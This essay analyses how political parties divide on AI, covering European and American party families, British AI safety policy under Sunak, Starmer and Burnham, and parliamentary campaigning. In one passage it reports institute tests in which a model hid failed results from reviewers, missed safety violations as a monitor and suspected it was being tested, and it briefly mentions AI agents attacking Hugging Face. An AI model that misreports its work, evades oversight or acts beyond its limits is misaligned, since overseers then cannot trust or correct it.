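Raw percentages would still mislead, because some parliaments are gloomier about AI than others. For each party in each year, Chueri and Törnberg therefore estimated p, the probability that a speech contains a given view:

logit(p) = α + year + family + country + party

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and α is a baseline. The key term is family, which gives the effect of belonging to a party family, such as the greens, after allowing for differences between years, countries and individual parties.

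Only about 4,500 of the 1.5 million speeches were about AI and work and came from the seven party families. That averages fewer than 140 per country over more than three years, so the results are much stronger evidence about party families across many countries than about any one party.

### Where the party families stand

Party families discuss AI and work about equally often, but they say very different things. The percentages in the table are shares of speeches that take a clear view.

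| Party family | How it describes AI's effect on work | What it mostly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine in ten speeches, opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulation |
| Greens | Leans toward threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in around a third | Enablement |
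| Radical right | Much the same, with slightly more threat | Enablement |

Across all parties, enablement made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Chueri and Törnberg call the main line of conflict the enablement–regulation axis, which runs from parties that want the state to speed up AI adoption to parties that want it to restrain adoption.

This left–right divide is lopsided, because social democrats are on the enabling side along with every party family to their right. In many European countries, the two traditional governing parties are a social democratic party and a conservative or Christian democratic one, so both would tend to favour adoption and most of the resistance would come from smaller parties. In the United States, however, one of the two main parties now demands binding rules on AI companies. Ideology may push American politicians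 in the expected directions, but the study gives little reason to expect as even a split in other countries.

Social democrats hold a middle position as a group, but they disagree among themselves. Those who see AI as a threat to workers mostly want rules, while those who see it as an opportunity overwhelmingly want investment. Chueri and Törnberg's examples from 2025 and 2026 include a British Labour speaker who acknowledged that AI would displace workers but stressed free training, and an Australian Labor speaker who wanted tighter limits to protect jobs or creative work. A social democratic party could move a long way along the axis if one of these groups took control.

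Radical-right parties have mostly not attacked AI, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs machines could do are more likely to vote for them. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about rights at work. Hawley and Bannon, who attack AI companies from the American populist right, therefore look unusual by international standards.

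The threat category is also mixed. Just over half of its material concerns lost jobs and income, but almost 15% concerns falling behind in the AI economy. A nationalist who fears that rivals will get better AI and a trade unionist who fears layoffs can both count as describing a threat, though they want opposite things. Some of the right's warnings may therefore be arguments for more AI.

### Parties in government

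Governing parties speak more favourably about AI than opposition parties of the same party family. They more often call it an opportunity and ask for investment, while opposition parties more often call it a threat and ask for rules. This finding comes from a separate model that controls for family, country and year. Chueri and Törnberg treat the gap as secondary to the differences between families.

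One proposed explanation for the gap between governing and opposition parties is that governments have more reason to promote AI, because they are responsible for economic growth and public services and usually have a national strategy to defend. This is plausible, but the comparison does not follow individual parties as they enter or leave office. The parties that reach government may be the more moderate members of their party families, which would produce the same gap even if holding office did not change their views.

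Which party holds office may explain some of the American split. Republicans have held the presidency since January 2025, and Democrats have pressed harder for federal rules since they lost it. But being in opposition can't be the whole explanation, because Biden made AI companies report their safety tests while he was president, and Democratic governors signed the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

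### Manifestos, speeches and votes in Europe

Other studies find a similar division outside national parliaments. *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (Hunter, 2026) analysed interviews, speeches and debates by party members in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 2016 and 2025. It found that ideology significantly affected how much they worried about AI taking jobs and whether they thought workers needed protective regulation.

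Manifestos are a useful check because a party approves them as a whole, whereas one member can make a speech that colleagues dislike. In *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), published by the German internet research institute CAIS, Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach studied manifestos for the 2024 European elections from the European parties and from major parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. They also interviewed members of the European Parliament. Left-leaning parties concentrated on regulation and AI's effects on society, while right-leaning parties stressed economic opportunity. This divide matches the parliamentary study's findings and extends beyond issues of work.

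But Goldmann and Weissenbach also found that AI was a minor campaign issue, and that parties shared a commitment to ethical, transparent and human-centred AI. Parties can easily endorse such principles in a manifesto, and their disagreements are easier to see when lawmakers amend a law. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* that a clear right–left divide emerged in February 2026, when lawmakers proposed amendments to a package revising the EU's AI Act.

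A European Parliament vote on AI and trade looks more like the lopsided pattern that Chueri and Törnberg describe. HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* shows that every Socialist and every member of the liberal group Renew who voted was in favour, as were 98% of the Greens, 89% of the European Conservatives and Reformists and 66% of the radical-right Patriots for Europe. Only 7% of The Left voted for it. The Left may have objected to the trade policy more than to the AI, so this one vote is suggestive at best.

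There is less evidence on how ideology affects what members of the European Parliament say about AI. A study by Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, summarised in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed, even after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The Parliament consistently expressed confidence that politicians could govern AI and called for coordinated regulation. These findings describe the Parliament as a whole, so parties within it could still have disagreed about how strict the regulation should be.

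The *Replication Package* from the research group clessn allows a more direct test. It matches what members said about AI with experts' ratings of their national parties, so that researchers can estimate how political orientation affects perceptions of the technology. The package contains data and code but no findings, so for now the manifestos and amendments are better evidence of a left–right divide at the European level than the speeches are.

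National circumstances also influence what politicians talk about. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. Members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's parliament connected AI with innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Two conservative parties with similar instincts could therefore reach different policies if one is focused on China's military and the other on consumer rights.

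### What talk about work leaves out

Chueri and Törnberg studied work, not AI safety, which is the biggest problem with using their results here. They excluded about 14,000 of the 19,411 speeches that their search found. A speech warning that humanity could lose control of AI would be among those excluded if it did not mention jobs or the economy. The study therefore cannot show which parties take up existential risk, and Chueri and Törnberg do not suggest that it can.

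Even the speeches that call for regulation have little to do with frontier AI. Of that material, 36.1% concerns copyright and protection for the media and creative industries, 27.2% concerns safeguards against job losses, 23.7% concerns regulation designed to be compatible with innovation, and 13% concerns matters such as software that manages workers. A party could support all of these without having a view on whether a company should be allowed to train a dangerous model.

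A politician can also be optimistic about AI's effect on work and still fear catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable has reason to expect both large gains in productivity and serious danger if people lose control of it. Sunak held roughly these views. In a study of AI and work, a politician like him would probably look like an ordinary pro-business conservative.

Parties can also line up differently on frontier AI. In May 2026, the European Parliament debated models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists, Renew and The Left all called for a new European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Their shared worry was dependence on foreign companies, not extinction. Still, The Left and the European People's Party, whose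 party families are far apart on the enablement–regulation axis, agreed that advanced models posed a problem.

In the US Congress, taking very advanced AI seriously seems to follow a different pattern from wanting rules for it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one language model to research every member's public statements and another to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Few members took it seriously, and ideology did not distinguish them from the rest. The roughly 20 named in the post include Sanders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who takes AGI seriously but does not discuss existential risk.

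By contrast, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that views on AI now largely follow party lines: most Democrats want more guardrails, and most Republicans prefer to leave the industry alone. The two findings are compatible, because a Republican who expects AGI soon might conclude that the United States must build it before China does, while a Democrat who has never thought about AGI might want rules because of fraud or job losses. But 20 members is a small sample, and the scores depend on the judgment of language models, so the finding that belief doesn't follow party is tentative.

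It may also be out of date. The speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied end in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the public alarm of September. That month Ted Cruz, who had tried to block state AI laws a year earlier, said on television that he was working on legislation to regulate AI's "catastrophic risks" with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the journalist Courtney Rozen reported. Democrats still led the calls for rules, but Cruz's remarks would have been hard to predict from his record on state laws.

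### Which families the American parties belong to

The European party families were not designed for the two American parties, and Chueri and Törnberg do not say in their main text where they placed them. The placement makes little difference for Republicans, who could be classed as conservatives or, arguably, as closer to the radical right because of Trump, since both families welcome AI.

The choice of party family matters much more for Democrats. They would be expected to speak of opportunity in more than 80% of speeches with a clear view if classed as liberals, but to mention threat and opportunity about equally if classed as social democrats. Neither family puts regulation first. Ideology, at least as this study measures it, therefore predicts the Republican position fairly well but not how strongly Democrats demand binding rules.

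Those demands are mostly about the companies that build frontier AI, so Democrats may still talk about work as other centre-left parties do. The US Congress as a whole was among the legislatures most inclined to describe AI as an opportunity for work, along with the parliaments of Canada, Taiwan and Germany.

The two-party system makes the comparison even harder. Sanders, for example, is formally an independent but sits with the Democrats in the Senate and has run for their presidential nomination. His office warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed a moratorium on new data centers. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician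 to call for an outright ban.

In much of Europe, a politician with Sanders's views might lead a separate party with a tenth of the seats. He could shape a law if a coalition needed his party's votes, but social democrats could also ignore him. In the United States he competes for influence inside one of the two parties that can win, alongside moderates who would belong to a different party family elsewhere. An average for "the Democrats" combines his views with theirs, and it also misses some alliances across parties. The German Marshall Fund took ten members of the European Parliament to meet American policymakers and concluded in *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* that AI debates "do not map neatly to partisan lines".

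Ideology alone does not determine party positions on AI, since American parties did not divide over it from the beginning. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some kinds that one might expect to be controversial. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and they examined only bills that became law, which probably makes the parties look more united than they were.

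Jacobson and her colleagues argue that neither party owned AI as an issue at first, and a bill's supporters could present it as a matter of insurance or hiring without starting a general argument about government and business. They call this "subsystem shopping", choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. In their account, cooperation became harder as AI got tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from cautious first steps to tougher rules.

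On this account, a party's ideology already implies a response to AI, but politicians adopt that response only once they see AI as part of an older dispute. Parties have long disagreed about jobs and workplace rights, which may be why the party families are so easy to tell apart when they discuss work. In 2023 the possibility of losing control of AI was not yet part of any such dispute in Britain, so a Conservative prime minister could take it up without contradicting his party's beliefs about business.

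## How British governments of both parties took up AI risk

A British prime minister can set up an AI unit inside a ministry, pay for it from the ministry's budget, appoint its head and invite other governments to a summit, all without a new law. Parliament doesn't usually vote on these steps separately, so members of the prime minister's own party seldom have to take sides. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have all worked this way. Their emphasis changed several times, but by December 2026 none of them had introduced a bill on frontier AI.

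### Sunak's institute and summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a statement of intended policy). Ministers proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and communications, apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. They proposed no new law or regulator. The paper mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of an unlikely but very serious danger.

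Sunak's interest grew quickly after that. In May he met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and his office's account listed existential threats among the subjects discussed. The government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, which ministers first presented largely as a way to build up British AI. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

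Under Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on the dangers of AI. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who later appeared in the Montana campaign advertisement. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to keep those models under control.

A fund that began mostly as industrial policy became a safety laboratory in about seven months, with little more than an appointment and a new name. Because it was set up this way, the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and a later minister could change its purpose just as easily.

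The institute's launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, though only voluntarily.

The summit caused arguments in Britain, but hardly any were between supporters and opponents of AI safety. The best-known Conservative objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who wanted him to withdraw China's invitation. Labour complained mainly that voluntary promises were too weak. More than 100 trade unions, charities and academics signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that neglected the people AI was already affecting. Some critics suspected that Sunak, who was far behind in the polls, was looking for a legacy, and they may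 have been partly right. These criticisms gave Conservative MPs little reason to rebel.

### Why a Conservative could fear extinction and not legislate

Sunak's reluctance to regulate is consistent with his fears about AI. If a badly designed law could drive companies away without removing the danger, a government that takes the danger seriously might reasonably start with research, which was the institute's job.

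The policy also suited his party. He presented existential risk as a matter for a few frontier companies, most of them American, so the policy put no burden on a British firm that used AI to do its accounts. Testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons resembles national security work, which Conservatives are usually happy for the state to do. Ministers could also contrast their approach with the EU's AI Act when they were looking for benefits from Brexit.

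The weakness in the case for waiting is that its supporters never said how much knowledge would be enough. In their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better. From then on, the two main parties officially differed mainly on timing.

### Starmer's promise of binding rules

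Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, the new government said in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, that it intended to find appropriate legislation. But it did not list an AI bill among those it was ready to introduce. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would come the following year, but it never appeared. Kyle had wanted it to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

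Ministers had several reasons to wait, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Donald Trump won the American presidency that month, and a British law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies could have started a dispute with him. Musicians, writers and film-makers were also fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission, and their allies in Parliament could have tried to amend any AI bill. By the summer of 2025 Kyle was talking about a larger bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, which was bound to take longer.

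The other reason was economic growth, which Starmer had made his government's main aim. In January 2025 he adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme of data centres, computing power and wider use of AI in public services. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, wrote the plan. *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Starmer told a committee of MPs in April that the risks must be balanced against "huge opportunities", although he was talking about AI in government departments, not frontier models.

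The preference for growth showed most clearly in July 2025, when an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, began her reply by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She then said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use".

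Regulation at the point of use means a regulator looks at what an AI system does in a particular setting. The medicines regulator, for example, would check a program that reads X-rays. This is a sensible way to deal with many present harms, but it doesn't cover a company that is training a dangerous model and hasn't yet sold it. The approach is very close to the one in the Conservative white paper of 2023. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, again listed it as one part of the government's policy, along with the institute and a private industry of AI auditors.

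Labour had therefore given up its promise of early legislation, but it still believed in the risk. In June 2025 the government published an analysis of long-term risks, including the possibility that AI would advance faster than safety measures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records that in January 2026 a minister in the House of Lords said the government was acting to make sure that advanced AI "remains safe and controllable", and credited the Conservatives with setting up the institute.

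### From safety to security

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute through a written statement, without a vote. In the statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025), he argued that Britain had to deal with the risks of AI to get the prosperity it wanted from it. He said the new name better described the staff's work and "the priorities that they have always focused on". The government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of those priorities, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

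Critics thought the government was trying to please Washington. Days earlier, JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected to the exclusion of bias.

The timing supports the critics, and Kyle did not explain why a name that had been acceptable for 15 months needed to change that week. But he seems to have been right that most of the technical work would continue. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute still calls itself the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research". Researchers continued to work on loss of control, although the word "safety" was dropped from the institute's name. Campaigners on discrimination had the most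 reason to feel abandoned, since the government had explicitly told them that the institute would not concentrate on their subject.

### Burnham's first months

Burnham, previously the mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer in July 2026. Shortly before that, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe asked people around Burnham what he planned to do about AI. Manthorpe concluded in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that "AI is not a priority for Burnham." Burnham's team thought the government was already getting a lot right. They wanted to use AI to improve public services and to spread its economic benefits beyond London, both of which Burnham already cared about.

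They also wanted to depend less on the United States, though they had not decided how. This had become pressing because the Trump administration had just cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, which showed that a decision in Washington could take a frontier model away from British users. A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said the Americans acted because of security flaws in the model and cut off their own companies too. Manthorpe wondered whether Burnham's low-priority policy would survive an "AI shock".

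It lasted about two months. In September, amid the public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report was accurate, it exposed the main weakness in Sunak's design, which is that the institute depends on companies' cooperation and can't test a model that a company withholds.

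Later that month Burnham went to the United Nations with a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, says he offered Britain as an honest broker. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports that he also said governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. On the same trip he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects the global rules Burnham wants, as Stan (2026) points out in *'Rise to this moment'*.

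### The institute's letter

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, and told them to treat the day as the start of a new conversation about AI. He read from a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, and then published it. Nate Burnikell, the institute's research director, and Henry de Zoete, its director and a former AI adviser to Sunak, signed the letter.

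They were mostly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They did not claim that recursive self-improvement had happened or certainly would. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of their evidence. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

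As companies hand more work to AI, they also rely more on AI to check it, and the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave reasons to doubt that this would go well. The model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

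The warning about timing matters most for British policy. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Sunak had set up the institute so that Britain could understand the risks before it passed laws. Its leaders were now telling a different prime minister that a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. They did not ask for a bill in the passages that Burnham read out, but it is difficult to accept their warning and still delay legislation for Sunak's reason.

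On the Friday before the session, attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, and officials took some services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack showed that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The attack was misuse by people rather than loss of control, so it calls for different remedies, such as better cyber defences. Burnham discussed both the attack and recursive self-improvement at the session, and an attack on the benefits system is much easier to explain to voters.

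### Four principles and a compact

Burnham offered four principles for other governments to discuss:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
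- AI for good: developers build AI for uses like science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would do harm.

The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who questioned Andy Burnham about the principles, thinks they echo a report that Byrne and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), however, Burnham said the intervention had come from the institute, other leaders and talks with the AI companies, some of which were themselves becoming worried.

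If there is no known method for making a model do what its developers intend, no company can fully satisfy the first principle today. A strict reading would require companies to stop building more capable systems until somebody finds a method. Burnham did not say this, and he did not propose the ban on superintelligence that some parliamentarians want. He seems to mean control as a goal for research and testing, at least for now. The principles on transparency and verification are more practical, because a company can report an incident or admit an inspector without first solving a scientific problem.

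Burnham hopes that the G20's leaders will turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's latest budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Apart from securing the compact, Burnham can do all of this without a new law on AI.

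### An agreement abroad before a bill at home

When MPs asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should first agree on common principles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has no timetable for a bill. Ministers can impose some further requirements through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, but Burnham admitted this bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

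There is a fair case for this order. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but most frontier models are developed in the United States by American companies. A company that disliked a British law could keep its newest model out of Britain and go on training it elsewhere. An agreement that included the United States and China would avoid this problem and reduce the fear that careful countries will lose the AI race.

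The case is weaker than it looks, though. A British law could at least give the institute a legal right to test models sold in the country, without getting in the way of an international agreement. California, which has fewer people than Britain, passed a frontier AI law without waiting for other governments, although it has more leverage because many of the companies are based there. And the G20 works by consensus and can't pass binding laws, so a compact might well consist of principles that governments apply as they like.

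It is also unclear who would sign. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. Trump's opposition may be why Burnham was careful to call guardrails "President Trump's phrase". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and mentions internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble, but without the United States it would exclude most of the companies.

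Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Domestic policy, however, had barely changed. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law. On 20 November, ten days before Burnham warned of a tipping point, the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators, much as Sunak's ministers had in 2023.

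### Agreement, officials and the wish to convene

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that it was "credit to Rishi Sunak" that Britain had the institute, which he called "a global asset". British prime ministers don't often praise opponents from the last government. Sunak still defends the institute, and told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that checking the companies' work is a job for democratic institutions. The two men appear to sincerely agree that losing control of AI is a real danger and that the state should have its own experts.

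It is less clear whether the two parties agree. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules and the Conservatives wanted to wait, so they disagreed about the most important question. Their policies converged because Labour put off its bill, not because either party persuaded the other. The policies they share carry little political risk, because no large group of British voters or donors loses anything when the government tests a model or holds a summit.

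The continuity owes more to officials and advisers than to agreement between the parties. Clifford worked on Sunak's summit and then wrote Starmer's growth plan. De Zoete advised Sunak and signed the letter to Burnham. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser under Starmer, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A new prime minister without strong views on AI will hear about it largely from people who have worked on its dangers for years. The institute is also well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

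But the letter can't have been what first changed Burnham's mind, because he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda two months before he received it. More likely, the September alarm made AI impossible to ignore, the coming G20 presidency gave him something to do about it, and the institute then supplied the evidence and much of the content. Trump heard the same public warnings and reached a different conclusion, so expert advice was also not enough without a leader willing to act on it.

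Britain's wish to bring other countries together probably did most to shape the form of its response. It has few frontier companies and cannot match American or Chinese spending, but it can host international meetings, as Sunak did at Bletchley. According to Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, Burnham described Britain at the United Nations as a possible bridge between countries. He also told MPs about its "convening role". Hosting and mediating suit a prime minister of either party because they bring prestige and don't require him to choose between the companies and their critics.

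Both prime ministers also dealt directly with the AI companies. Sunak met Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in May 2023. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his announcement and planned to speak to Altman soon after. These contacts seem too simple an explanation for why neither man proposed a binding law, because Amodei was publicly asking for legislation by November 2026. But both prime ministers relied on the companies for information and access to models, and a bill with penalties would put that cooperation at risk. It would also make Labour and Conservative MPs vote on what the companies must do, which neither government has yet asked of them.

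## How Britain's Parliament and opposition parties divide on AI

If the government doesn't propose a law on frontier AI, British politicians who want one can still introduce their own bills, try to amend the government's bills, investigate the subject in committees, or sign public letters. These routes seldom produce a law that ministers oppose, and all of them work better with allies in other parties.

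### Routes open to politicians outside government

The government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons. It leaves 13 Fridays in a normal session for private members' bills, which come from politicians who aren't ministers. A ballot gives 20 MPs first claim on that time, and other bills wait behind theirs. At 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs haven't reached, and one shout of "Object" stops a bill for the day. Parallel Parliament (2025) records MPs stopping one bill after another this way on a Friday in July 2025, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same title was still waiting 16 months later.

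A single MP can block a backbencher's bill by shouting "Object", so backbenchers have good reason to recruit supporters in every party. But the government's own MPs can object too, so even a popular bill will usually fail if ministers dislike it.

No party has a majority in the House of Lords, and most peers sit for life, so they can spend years on a subject that wins no votes. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has done this with AI. His bill to create an AI regulator passed the Lords in May 2024, and at its final stage he thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat spokespeople for supporting all its principles (*Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*). The bill died when Parliament broke up for the general election. Labour won and did not revive it, which suggests that an opposition party's support for AI rules is a poor guide to what it will do in office. Holmes introduced a new version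 in March 2025, but bills like his are "extremely unlikely to become law", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

Select committees are groups of MPs or peers from several parties who take evidence and publish reports. Members usually try to agree on every word, since a unanimous report carries more weight, and this tends to keep party arguments out. The government normally has to reply within two months but doesn't have to agree, as its answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights showed. The November report by Liam Byrne and his colleagues may have had more influence, if Byrne is right that Burnham's four principles echo it.

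Committees also create alliances across parties. Holmes sits on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee with the Liberal Democrat Lord McNally, under a Labour chair, Baroness Keeley. In June 2026 Holmes opened a debate by calling for an AI bill to cover the whole economy, and McNally, who spoke next, praised their work together (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Backbenchers can get a debate more easily than anything else, partly because debates commit nobody to anything. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened one on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

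### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a group that campaigns on existential risk, has used nearly all of these routes. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and has had about three full-time policy advisers there. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its method as "funnel based". The group approaches many politicians, briefs those who agree to meet, and asks those it persuades to sign a statement. It then helps some of them open a debate or propose a change to a bill.

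By July 2026 more than 125 parliamentarians had signed, recognising superintelligence as a global and national security threat and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. That is under a tenth of the members of the two houses, but a lot for such a small team.

ControlAI describes its support as cross-party, and debates in Parliament bear this out. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and said there might be only five years to do so (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Labour's Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for supporting him (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

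None of this shows which parties are more receptive. Judging that from a list of supporters would also require knowing how many members of each party ControlAI approached and how many said no. Politicians who dislike the group's message can also decline to meet it, which leaves no record.

In his debate, Hunt recommended the approach of the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into embryo research in the 1980s. Parliament later turned her committee's proposals into a licensing authority and a firm 14-day limit on keeping embryos in the laboratory. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones replied that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier and that, sadly, nobody had followed it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Warnock's approach is an attractive precedent because the 14-day limit has survived governments of both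 parties. However, her inquiry concerned research in British laboratories, and most frontier AI companies are American.

In March 2026 the campaign moved from debates to legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher from Leeds, joined MPs of other parties in proposing an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models as a last resort. Backbenchers' own bills compete for limited debating time on Fridays, but an amendment to a government bill avoids this because ministers have already found time for the bill. The government can usually vote such amendments down, however. In July Sobel was still encouraging the House of Lords to take his up.

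### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Sobel went much further on 8 September 2026, when he used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The rule lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law before the main business of the day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion just before the Health Bill. An MP gets a much better audience at that hour than on a Friday, but no time for the bill's later stages.

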